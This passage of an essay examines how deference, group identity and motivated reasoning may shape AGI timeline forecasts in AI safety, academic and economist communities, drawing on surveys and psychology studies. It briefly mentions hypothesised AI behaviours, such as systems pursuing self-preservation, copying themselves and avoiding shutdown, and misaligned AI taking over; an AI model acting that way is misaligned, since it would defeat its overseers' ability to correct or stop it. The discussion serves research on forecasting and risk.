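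Most deference is only partial. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent forecasters, and their average will typically miss by more than seven years.

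People in effective altruism have worried about this for some time. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that members were treating one another's predicted dates for AGI as independent when nearly all the dates came from the same ten or so people. This might make the community too confident and lead people who talk to each other a lot to settle on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke suggested that anyone who gives a date should also say whose judgement it relies on.

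A reader replied with an example from around 2018, when more than a dozen people had told the reader that AI was about to reach a certain capability. When asked why, a couple of them said they had heard it from smart people they knew. The claim had originally come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The reader had forgotten which capability it was but remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him had worked well, but the dozen people were all repeating one forecast.

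People can defer to others without noticing. Another reader observed that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may believe they have weighed the reasons when they have mostly adopted the speaker's conclusion. The reasons are probably also selective, since people tend to repeat the arguments that support their own view. A third reader described the opposite habit, "anti-deference". If Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, says that current methods cannot produce AGI, people who distrust him may become more confident that AGI is close.

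In October 2022, Clarke ran a small survey to find out whose views on AGI timelines people relied on. The 91 respondents used the EA Forum or LessWrong, websites that host much of the discussion of timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions, so these five people may represent only about three independent sources.

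The respondents were volunteers, and some may have overstated their independence, because having one's own view earns status on these sites. One LessWrong reader admitted that even their own opinions drew heavily on dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo. Still, many respondents named themselves, and those who named others chose a wider range of people than Clarke had feared.

Selection and deference are also hard to separate, because the same writers may both recruit people and influence when they expect AGI. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of the most prominent AI safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writings helped lead them into the field. People who join through the same books and essays are likely to share some beliefs before they meet.

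Academic researchers may defer to others too. Few of Grace and colleagues' respondents had thought hard about timing, so many may have relied on a general impression of what their peers believe. But the dates they gave vary too widely for them all to be relying on the same few people.

### Following people before and after they join

A single survey of current members can't separate selection from what happens to people after they join. A better study would survey everyone who applies to a safety course or a job about when they expect AGI, then survey them again a year or two later, including those who were turned down. A gap due to selection would already exist when people apply. If membership changes beliefs, the predictions of accepted applicants would drift away from those of rejected applicants. News about AI reaches both groups, so news alone should not cause this drift.

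BlueDot Impact did part of this in *2022 ai alignment course impact*, which traced the careers of 342 participants in its AI safety course. It estimated that 18 of them worked on AI safety when it accepted them, and 123 did at the time of the follow-up. The study didn't track beliefs about when AGI will arrive. BlueDot Impact had application forms for all 342 participants, so it could have recorded those beliefs before the course began by adding one question.

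If people's AGI forecasts shifted after they joined a community, that would still not prove motivated reasoning, because new members also learn things, hear their colleagues' forecasts and may feel pressure to agree. To isolate the effect of a career stake, researchers could compare people who took the same course and then narrowly won or narrowly missed funding for a safety job. The two groups should be alike in knowledge and initial beliefs, so if the winners' forecasts then shifted further toward early dates, the job would be a likely cause. Researchers would still need to check how much the winners had learned from their new colleagues. They would also need to keep tracking people who left the field. Otherwise, if people who expected AGI later were more likely to leave, the average forecast would become earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

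## Has a timeline become a sign of belonging?

Researchers may show their colleagues that they belong by what they say, or don't say, about when AGI will arrive. A newcomer to the safety field might settle on an early date because all their colleagues have one, while a new professor of machine learning might learn not to mention AGI at all after a few colleagues react with disapproval.

*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) sets out social identity theory, the best-known explanation of such behaviour. People draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to compare well with others. Even a trivial division can trigger this. In experiments, psychologists divided strangers into two groups by a coin toss or by their taste in paintings, then asked them to share out rewards. People tended to favour their own group, sometimes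 even when this left it with less than it could have had.

Those experiments studied rewards rather than beliefs, but a belief can separate groups as well as a coin toss can if outsiders don't share it. A predicted date for AGI is well suited to this because it is easy to mention in conversation, communities differ about it, and nobody can yet check who is right.

A predicted date for AGI works as a group marker if members know which answer their colleagues expect, lose standing if they give a different one, and judge strangers by their answers. Members' answers should also be more uniform in public than in private.

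### Do members know the expected answer?

In a forum post, one member of the effective altruism movement tried to describe the outlook of its AI safety wing, admitting that the description was based on "vibes" from several years of conversations. According to the post, people in this wing think AGI will probably arrive soon and superintelligence may follow shortly after, and they see most other questions in that light. "Soon" could mean 2027, five years or a decade. People who share this outlook are called "AGI-pilled" in slang. The author thought that people in the wing often change their minds about the details, such as whether language models will lead to AGI, but rarely abandon the outlook.

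If that is right, the expected answer is "soon enough to matter" rather than a particular year. This fits the evidence on dates fairly well. None of the 59 safety leaders in the Summit survey gave a date after 2045, but Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the people forum users trusted most on timelines, had medians far apart.

The description doesn't cover the whole safety field. A reader who had attended a broader AI safety conference replied that people there were cautious and uncertain. They thought the dangers were likely enough to work on rather than nearly certain, and they also worried about war, pandemics and inequality. The author agreed and limited the claim to safety people within effective altruism.

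Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. On this account, AGI forecasts inform members, and making and discussing them is also something members do together.

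In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because the problem feels urgent. Transformer likewise describes an intellectual ecosystem that worried researchers built for themselves. It freed them from academia's baggage, but they may also have lost some of academia's strengths. A newcomer could easily pick up a group's usual date in such a setting. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community develops and sustains itself. Their account is qualitative and doesn't measure how closely members' dates agree or how much the community changed them.

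Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. Of those surveyed, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the academics averaged 3.18, barely above the midpoint, and industry staff averaged 2.93. Opinion was widely scattered. The standard deviation for the whole sample was 1.31, close to the 1.41 it would have been if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers.

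If academics have a shared position on how far away AGI is, these respondents did not follow it. However, the question is an imperfect measure of when people expect AGI, because someone who expects it in 2060 might or might not think it worth worrying about now. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The safety researchers in the sample rejected the statement much more firmly, averaging 1.86. But Field's averages for this group are all consistent with it having only seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field was also a fellow.

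### What does dissent cost?

The post on the shared outlook lists four ways in which people who hold it sometimes explain away disagreement. They may say that dissenters haven't engaged seriously with the arguments, that their reasoning is poor or motivated, that they are evil, or that they are so frightened that they are trying to cope by denying the danger. Someone who accepts one of these explanations has little reason to listen to what the dissenter says.

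In April 2025 another writer predicted on the EA Forum that AGI would not exist, or even be imminent, at the start of 2030. Most of the post was about benchmarks, surveys and economic data, but the writer also called the people who expect AGI soon insular and intolerant of disagreement, "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". One reader found that passage very uncharitable, given the detailed research behind *AI 2027*, and called the writer's selection of benchmark scores "somewhat disingenuous". The writer replied that the word was unnecessarily hostile. A dissenter on the forum complained of downvotes, personal insults and accusations of bad faith, and said that only masochism kept them posting.

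Still, the prediction ended with a positive score and more than 50 comments, many of them patient arguments about how to measure progress. Some of the hostility may also have been a response to the label "niche subculture" rather than to the forecast.

Fear could produce the same kind of friction as loyalty. A LessWrong commenter called timelines one of the "dividing lines" between tightly knit clusters in the safety community, and said discussing them had become a bit like politics. The commenter did not think anyone intended this. People who believe AGI might arrive in two years and will probably kill them find it very hard to stay calm, so a conversation with someone who expects it later becomes tense.

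People who took AGI seriously have also faced stigma among academics and critics of the industry. Ahmed told Overthink that many of the people she met in her research seemed to be looking above all for a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma, presumably because they expected to meet it elsewhere. The physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them would have given them some reason to expect it. In 2025 an article in MIT Technology Review treated AGI as a conspiracy theory. One of Field's respondents, objecting to a text that extrapolated from past trends, wrote that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that". The remark treats rejecting the method as part of being a scientist, so a colleague who disagreed would risk looking unscientific as well as being wrong about trends.

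*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview with Ahmed and three other critics, contains equally blunt dismissals. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, said of the post-human future he thinks AGI's proponents want, "It's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." His colleague Jenna Burrell said that "optimism" had become a dirty word in her community because people use it to shut down criticism. Neither was talking about when AGI would arrive, but a young researcher in their circle who thought it likely by 2030 might hesitate to say so.

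Academic critics of the AI industry say they are penalized for their views too. Burrell and Metcalf put together a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, which included the study by Ahmed and colleagues, partly because papers about power in the industry were hard to publish. Metcalf recalled earlier reviewers objecting that such papers were too negative about the computing community. So safety researchers, their critics on the forums and the academic critics all describe themselves as dissenters who suffer for their views. They could all be right, because groups differ in which views they respect.

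Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal, drawn from a few forum posts and comments, remarks in two podcasts, and some written answers that Field selected. People who felt mistreated are more likely to write about it than people who disagreed pleasantly. Nobody has counted how often someone lost a job, a grant or an invitation because of when they expected AGI. For the safety field, such a count would have to include people like Cotra, whom forum users continued to trust even though she expected AGI later than the field's best-known figures did.

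### Do people use dates to sort strangers?

Both sides have labels for people they have barely met. Field writes that online debate about AI risk has become tribal, with opponents calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". The philosopher Émile Torres, another guest in Hendrix's interview, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and argues that without them almost nobody would be talking about AGI. Torres spent ten years inside the movement, and its historical links to the founders of AI companies are real. But once "TESCREAList" becomes a label for people, critics can use it to dismiss an early date because of who gave it, much as people in the safety field can dismiss a late one as "coping".

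Torres also said that many employees of these companies reject the ideology or don't know about it. Ahmed described meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. They belonged to the community without accepting all its ideas, which should be difficult if members strictly enforce the beliefs.

Questions, like labels, can sort people into camps. Safety researchers often open a conversation about someone's work by asking "what's your threat model?", and the usual answer is some version of a capable, misaligned AI taking over. Someone who doubts the whole picture has no good reply. When Kokotajlo debated Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who writes with Arvind Narayanan about the limits of AI, he asked how Kapoor thought the future would unfold. Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote that forecasting by scenario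 makes sense only within the other side's worldview. The question was reasonable for a forecaster to ask, and the objection was reasonable too, but a listener could have told from the exchange which camp each man belonged to before either had named a year.

Vocabulary is probably the quickest way to tell which group someone belongs to. Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Another was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of the first term and 80% had at most heard of the second.

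Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. However, the familiar group contained at most about 25 people, so 15% of it is three or four people.

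Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. That is plausible, but the survey can't separate knowledge of safety research from membership in the safety community. Somebody who knows what coherent extrapolated volition means has very likely spent time among people who use the phrase, and may have picked up their opinions too. The safety researchers knew less than others about Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, so a sceptical professor could use Field's reasoning to conclude that worry about AI comes from unfamiliarity with how machine learning works.

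Field also found that respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

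The beliefs in each cluster support one another logically, so the split into two clusters need not come from group loyalty. For example, if an AI has no goals, it won't resist being switched off, and there is less to fear. Group loyalty would be a better explanation if the clusters also included beliefs with no logical connection to the rest. The survey included one possible belief of this kind, that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake, but agreement with it correlated little with respondents' other views.

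The clusters also don't correspond to early and late dates. Field's timeline question was about when people wanted AGI to be built, not when they expected it. Those who saw AI as a tool preferred it sooner, while safety researchers mostly wanted it "eventually, but not soon". Many people in the safety field therefore expect AGI earlier than they want it, so their dates can't simply reflect what their side wants.

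Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None of the readings changed opinions much, and Field suggests this may be partly due to defensiveness. But each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people completed that part of the survey. Someone with no loyalty to either side might also keep a considered opinion after reading one short text.

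### Can a group marker be true?

Communities also form around beliefs that their members hold for good reasons. A geologist who announced that the Earth was 6,000 years old would lose standing among colleagues, but the accepted age of about 4.5 billion years is still correct. The safety field attracted people who thought that advanced AI might be dangerous and might arrive in their lifetimes, so it would be strange if its members did not share some version of that belief.

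Critics call the expectation of AGI "millennialist", comparing it to religious hopes and fears of an imminent paradise or apocalypse. One reader of the post about the shared outlook thought the comparison was apt and a reason for extra scrutiny, but not a refutation of the belief.

The comparison with geology is imperfect, because a student who doubts the age of the Earth can look at measurements of radioactive decay in old rocks. No comparable measurements exist for the arrival date of AGI, so a student who doubts a forecast of 2032 or 2070 has to rely much more on the judgement of people they respect. Their wish to be respected in return can therefore influence their answer more.

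Comparing public with private answers would help to distinguish sincere agreement from agreement for show, because people who sincerely agree, as geologists do about the age of the Earth, would give the same answer in both settings. Researchers could ask a random half of the attendees at a safety conference and at a machine learning conference to give their AGI dates under their own names, and the rest to answer anonymously. If dates are markers of belonging, the named answers should be closer together than the anonymous ones at both conferences. AI Impacts' comparison of public predictions with surveys came closest to this, but it measured how early the dates were, not how closely they agreed, and it compared different people. Finding no difference would not rule out social influence, since people who have spent years in a community may sincerely believe what they first said in order to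 fit in.

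## Do people bend evidence to protect their group's timeline?

A researcher who repeats colleagues' views on AGI to fit in may come to believe them. Motivated reasoning is one way this could happen, because someone who scrutinises only unwelcome results will still feel they have followed the evidence.

### Why a group's view is worth protecting

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. She argued that both goals work by influencing which memories and rules of thumb people use. Students who want to believe they will do well may remember more of their successes than their failures and build a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They don't notice that they also know things that support the opposite conclusion.

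Kunda argues, however, that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the evidence is strong. Motives should therefore matter most when the evidence leaves room for several answers, which is especially true of the evidence about AGI. When a new model's test score jumps, one person can say that progress is continuing and another that the test questions leaked into the training data, and either might be right.

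The Yale law professor Dan Kahan uses the theory of identity-protective cognition to try to explain why people would want to reach their group's conclusion. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues point out that an ordinary citizen is not harmed by being wrong about climate change, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to affect it. But disagreeing with friends and colleagues about climate change can lose that person trust, standing and even work. Each individual therefore benefits from protecting the group's view, even though society does worse when everybody does it.

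Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions lead people to bend evidence to protect their group. Americans are not divided over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. A belief must first become a symbol of group membership, as AGI dates may have in some circles.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on 1,111 American adults. Some of them read about a trial of a new skin cream and saw these results, which Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also used:

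| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. The right answer was worse, because 75% of the people who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who did not (107 out of 128). At a glance the cream seems to work, since 223 is much larger than both the number of users who got worse (75) and the number of non-users who got better (107). Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

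The remaining participants saw the same four numbers, presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns now counted cities where crime had gone up or down, and half the tables again had the headings swapped. Each person saw only one of the four tables. Kahan and colleagues also measured participants' political outlook and numeracy (skill at reasoning with numbers).

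59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better and politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun ban version, less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their political side than when it contradicted it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues think the numerate participants worked out the proportions only when the obvious but wrong reading went against their politics. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, but only 3 points more likely when it didn't. For liberals, the figures were 32 and 11 points.

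This result became famous because it suggested that skill makes people more biased. If the same were true of beliefs about AGI, machine learning professors and professional forecasters might be especially good at defending their own community's dates. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been very small.

### Does skill make the bias worse?

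Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect of numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced it in Australia, six studies that failed to, and three with mixed results. One of the six, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), gave 1,114 people similar problems about topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in any scenario.

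Kahan had objected that early failed replications used samples that were too small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a representative panel of Americans, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel met this objection. They kept the original table's numbers and its topic, gun control, and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

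Across the five topics, people were 9.3 points more likely to get the problem right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by about the same amount whether or not it did, so numeracy didn't magnify this bias. On gun control, the political gap was larger among less numerate people (19 points) than among more numerate ones (2 points), though that difference could have been due to chance.

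Motivated reasoning may also depend on how complex the topic is. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicised subjects, found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at recognising true facts that contradicted their own positions. On some topics, however, higher ability was associated with more motivated reasoning, and there was more motivated reasoning on more complex topics. The timing of AGI is a very complex topic, so the general result is weak evidence that experts judge it fairly.

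### Honest readers can look biased

Even the 9.3 points may not be due to motives. Kunda recalls that critics of research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s commonly objected that people might draw convenient conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make a modern version of this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Swapping the headings of Kahan's table changes both whether the result suits a person's politics and whether it fits their earlier beliefs, so randomly assigning people to the tables can't separate the two. Experiments that change which party endorses a claim have the same problem.

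This could happen with evidence about AI. Suppose two readers disagree about the claim that AI is already greatly speeding up research at AI companies. The believer thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true, and the doubter thinks it is 20% likely. Both read a report that says the claim is false, and both start out thinking the report's source is 70% likely to be reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time.

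Each reader should now update their trust in the source using Bayes' rule:

trust after the report = 0.7 × a / (0.7 × a + 0.3 × 0.5)

Here a is the reader's estimate of the chance that a reliable source would have made this report. The believer thinks a reliable source would probably have confirmed the claim, so a is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. For the doubter, a is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

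| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Trust in the source before the report | 70% | 70% |
| Trust in the source after the report | 55% | 78% |
| Belief in the claim after the report | 53% | 7% |

The believer now thinks the source is only slightly more likely than not to be reliable, while the doubter trusts it more than before. If they discussed the report, each might accuse the other of judging it by its conclusion. Both would be right, even though both reasoned correctly and neither had a motive to favor a particular conclusion.

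In this example both readers lowered their confidence in the claim, and the gap between them narrowed from 60 points to 46. A believer who became more confident after reading the report would be much harder to defend as reasonable. Uneven trust in sources is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning about AGI, and changing a belief in the opposite direction to the evidence is a stronger sign of it.

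The objection doesn't explain where the 80% and the 20% came from. If the believer picked up the 80% from friends and never questioned it, group loyalty could have biased the conclusion before the report arrived. Prior beliefs also explain only part of what Stagnaro found with Tappin and Rand, who had raised the objection. They had asked participants for their position on the topic beforehand, and accounting for it reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1. But one question may not capture everything a person believes about a topic, so part of the remaining 8.1 points could still come from prior beliefs. Yu and Opfer's results point towards prior beliefs. Among 1,000 adults, they found Kahan's pattern when they sorted people by their earlier attitude to gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity.

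Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by asking people for their median estimate of a fact, so that they thought the truth was equally likely to be higher or lower. He then gave them a message saying their estimate was too high or too low, and asked how much they trusted its source. A person without a motive has no reason to trust one message more than the other. In the example above, someone who thought the claim exactly 50% likely would put a at 0.5 and keep their trust at 70%, whatever the source reported. Thaler's participants trusted messages more when they suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is the best evidence here that motives themselves affect how people weigh political evidence.

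### Are AGI forecasters like Kahan's voters?

Kahan's theory starts from the fact that a voter's mistake about climate change does the voter no harm. A mistake about when AGI will arrive is more likely to harm people who work on AI, so they have a personal reason to get the date right. A safety researcher who wrongly expects AGI in 2030 might skip a doctorate or abandon a project that would have succeeded in 2040. A professor who wrongly expects it in 2070 might spend years training students for work that machines will soon do.

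But they may also have more to lose by disagreeing with their group. A voter who falls out with one set of friends over gun control can find others. In a field of a few thousand people, a person's friends, employer, reviewers and funders may all know one another. We can't tell from the theory whether the wish to be right or the wish to belong will be stronger.

Unlike voters, forecasters also have some of their predictions scored. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. This worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence, and wanting to be accurate didn't help when people had no better method to use. A superforecaster predicting next year's benchmark scores knows in advance that somebody will check the answer. It will be a long time before anyone can check a prediction that AGI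 will arrive in 2050, and there is no proven method for making one.

Scoring should therefore reduce bias more in short-range forecasts than in AGI dates. The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel did agree more closely about the near future, but they might have done so without scoring, because the near future is easier to predict.

There is no well-known experiment like Kahan's or Thaler's on AGI timelines. Field assigned readings at random and studied opinions about AI and its risks, but did not test whether people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence about dates differently. The nearest evidence comes from a long, structured argument about whether AI will destroy humanity.

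### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

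Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most attended sessions with AI risk experts. All participants debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side. On each call, the pair summarised each other's positions and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative.

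Hardly anyone changed their mind by much. The skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public starting to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the skeptics.

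Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against a lack of effort or understanding, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either. One of the best of the roughly 250 possible cruxes that participants and organisers came up with was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

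Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI would gain power, and less of it was about whether very capable AI would exist this century.

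Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, had driven others to extinction. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traces disagreement about existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect. Such analysis can identify the assumptions that divide two sides, but it can't rule out motivated reasoning. On Kunda's account, someone who wants a conclusion will often find sensible assumptions that lead to it.

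*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* raises motivated reasoning only as a possible source of disagreement, alongside explicit arguments and worldviews that are hard to put into words. Members of both groups expected to change their own forecasts considerably if their peers changed theirs, which could point to group influence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a peer's change of mind would suggest important new information, but they couldn't rule out a wish to agree with the group.

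The lack of change in participants' views is not strong evidence of motivated reasoning. The organisers had picked people who disagreed sharply, and many of them had probably heard the main arguments before and so had little reason to update on hearing them again. The participants may not have been unusually stubborn, either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

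### How to test AGI forecasters

Researchers could adapt Thaler's method to find out whether people bend evidence about timelines. They would need about 20 facts about AI that are settled but not yet public, such as a new model's score on a private test or the time an AI tool saved a team of programmers. For each fact, participants would guess a figure that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They would then receive a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. Participants would know from the start that each message had a 70% chance of coming from a reliable source, and after reading it they would say how likely they now thought it was that the source was reliable.

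A participant without a motive should keep answering 70%. If people who expect AGI early trusted reports of faster progress more than reports of slower progress, and people who expect it late did the reverse, both sides would be bending evidence. Questions about rivers or populations would show whether some people trust the word "higher" more regardless of topic. The researchers would also have to check that the figures were people's medians, because someone who deliberately guessed low could find "higher" more believable without being biased.

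The researchers could test whether loyalty causes any bias by telling a random half of the participants that colleagues would see their answers. If people are protecting their standing, the bias should be larger in that half. The test would be especially informative in the safety field, where many people expect AGI sooner than they want it. Group loyalty would lead them to trust reports of fast progress, while wishful thinking would lead them to trust reports of slow progress.

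The main practical problem is that the groups are small. If each person solved a single problem like Kahan's, researchers would need roughly 460 people in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 9.3 points. The Summit survey of safety leaders has only 59 published answers. If each person saw 20 facts instead, researchers could compare each participant's trust in welcome and unwelcome messages, and a few dozen people from each community might be enough.

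## Are economists sceptical of transformative AI, and is it their training?

Economists would be a good group to test for this kind of bias, because they have a reputation for doubting that AI will be transformative, meaning that it will change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, thinks mainstream economists suffer from "tunnel vision". In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker compares talking to economists about AI to his experience in March 2020, when he flew home to London in gloves and a mask and his family laughed at his caution. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a LessWrong post, blames economics training itself.

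An economist who expects AGI soon can still doubt that it will change growth and jobs quickly. To find out whether economists think AGI is far off, researchers need to ask them separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects.

### What economists forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The AI experts were 27 staff of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

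All respondents first estimated how likely three scenarios were for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. Respondents then forecast the US economy, first based on their own expectations and then assuming each scenario in turn. The growth figures below are median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050.

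| Group | Average chance of moderate or rapid AI progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists were no more doubtful about AI's abilities than the AI experts. When LEAP's organisers put the same scenarios to their own panel in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance and the median computer scientist gave it 15%. Economists in the main study also expected a larger fall in the share of American adults working or looking for work, from 62% today to 58.3% in 2050, compared with about 60% in the AI experts' forecast.

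The economists' growth forecasts were modest, but people without training in economics didn't give much higher figures for 2030, which suggests that the training doesn't make people cautious about growth. The economists were also more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% with nine other forecasts for the same period, and eight of those were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

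A clear gap appears only when people assume rapid progress. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows by 5.3% doubles in 13 to 14. The gap is mostly among the highest forecasts, so economists and AI experts differ less in what they think is likely than in how many of them take very fast growth seriously. The lowest quarter of forecasts were at or below 3.0% for economists and 3.1% for AI experts, but the highest quarter started at 4.5% for economists and 10% for AI experts.

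The survey may understate how much economists differ from other groups. One of the superforecasters, writing in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), was shocked by how little change the others expected. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. He noted that only 30 AI industry professionals took part, from an invitation list of about 2,200. He suspected that those who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time off work for a survey. He also thought that participants relied too heavily on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Relying on the same data would have pulled every group towards the same figure and made economists look more typical than they are.

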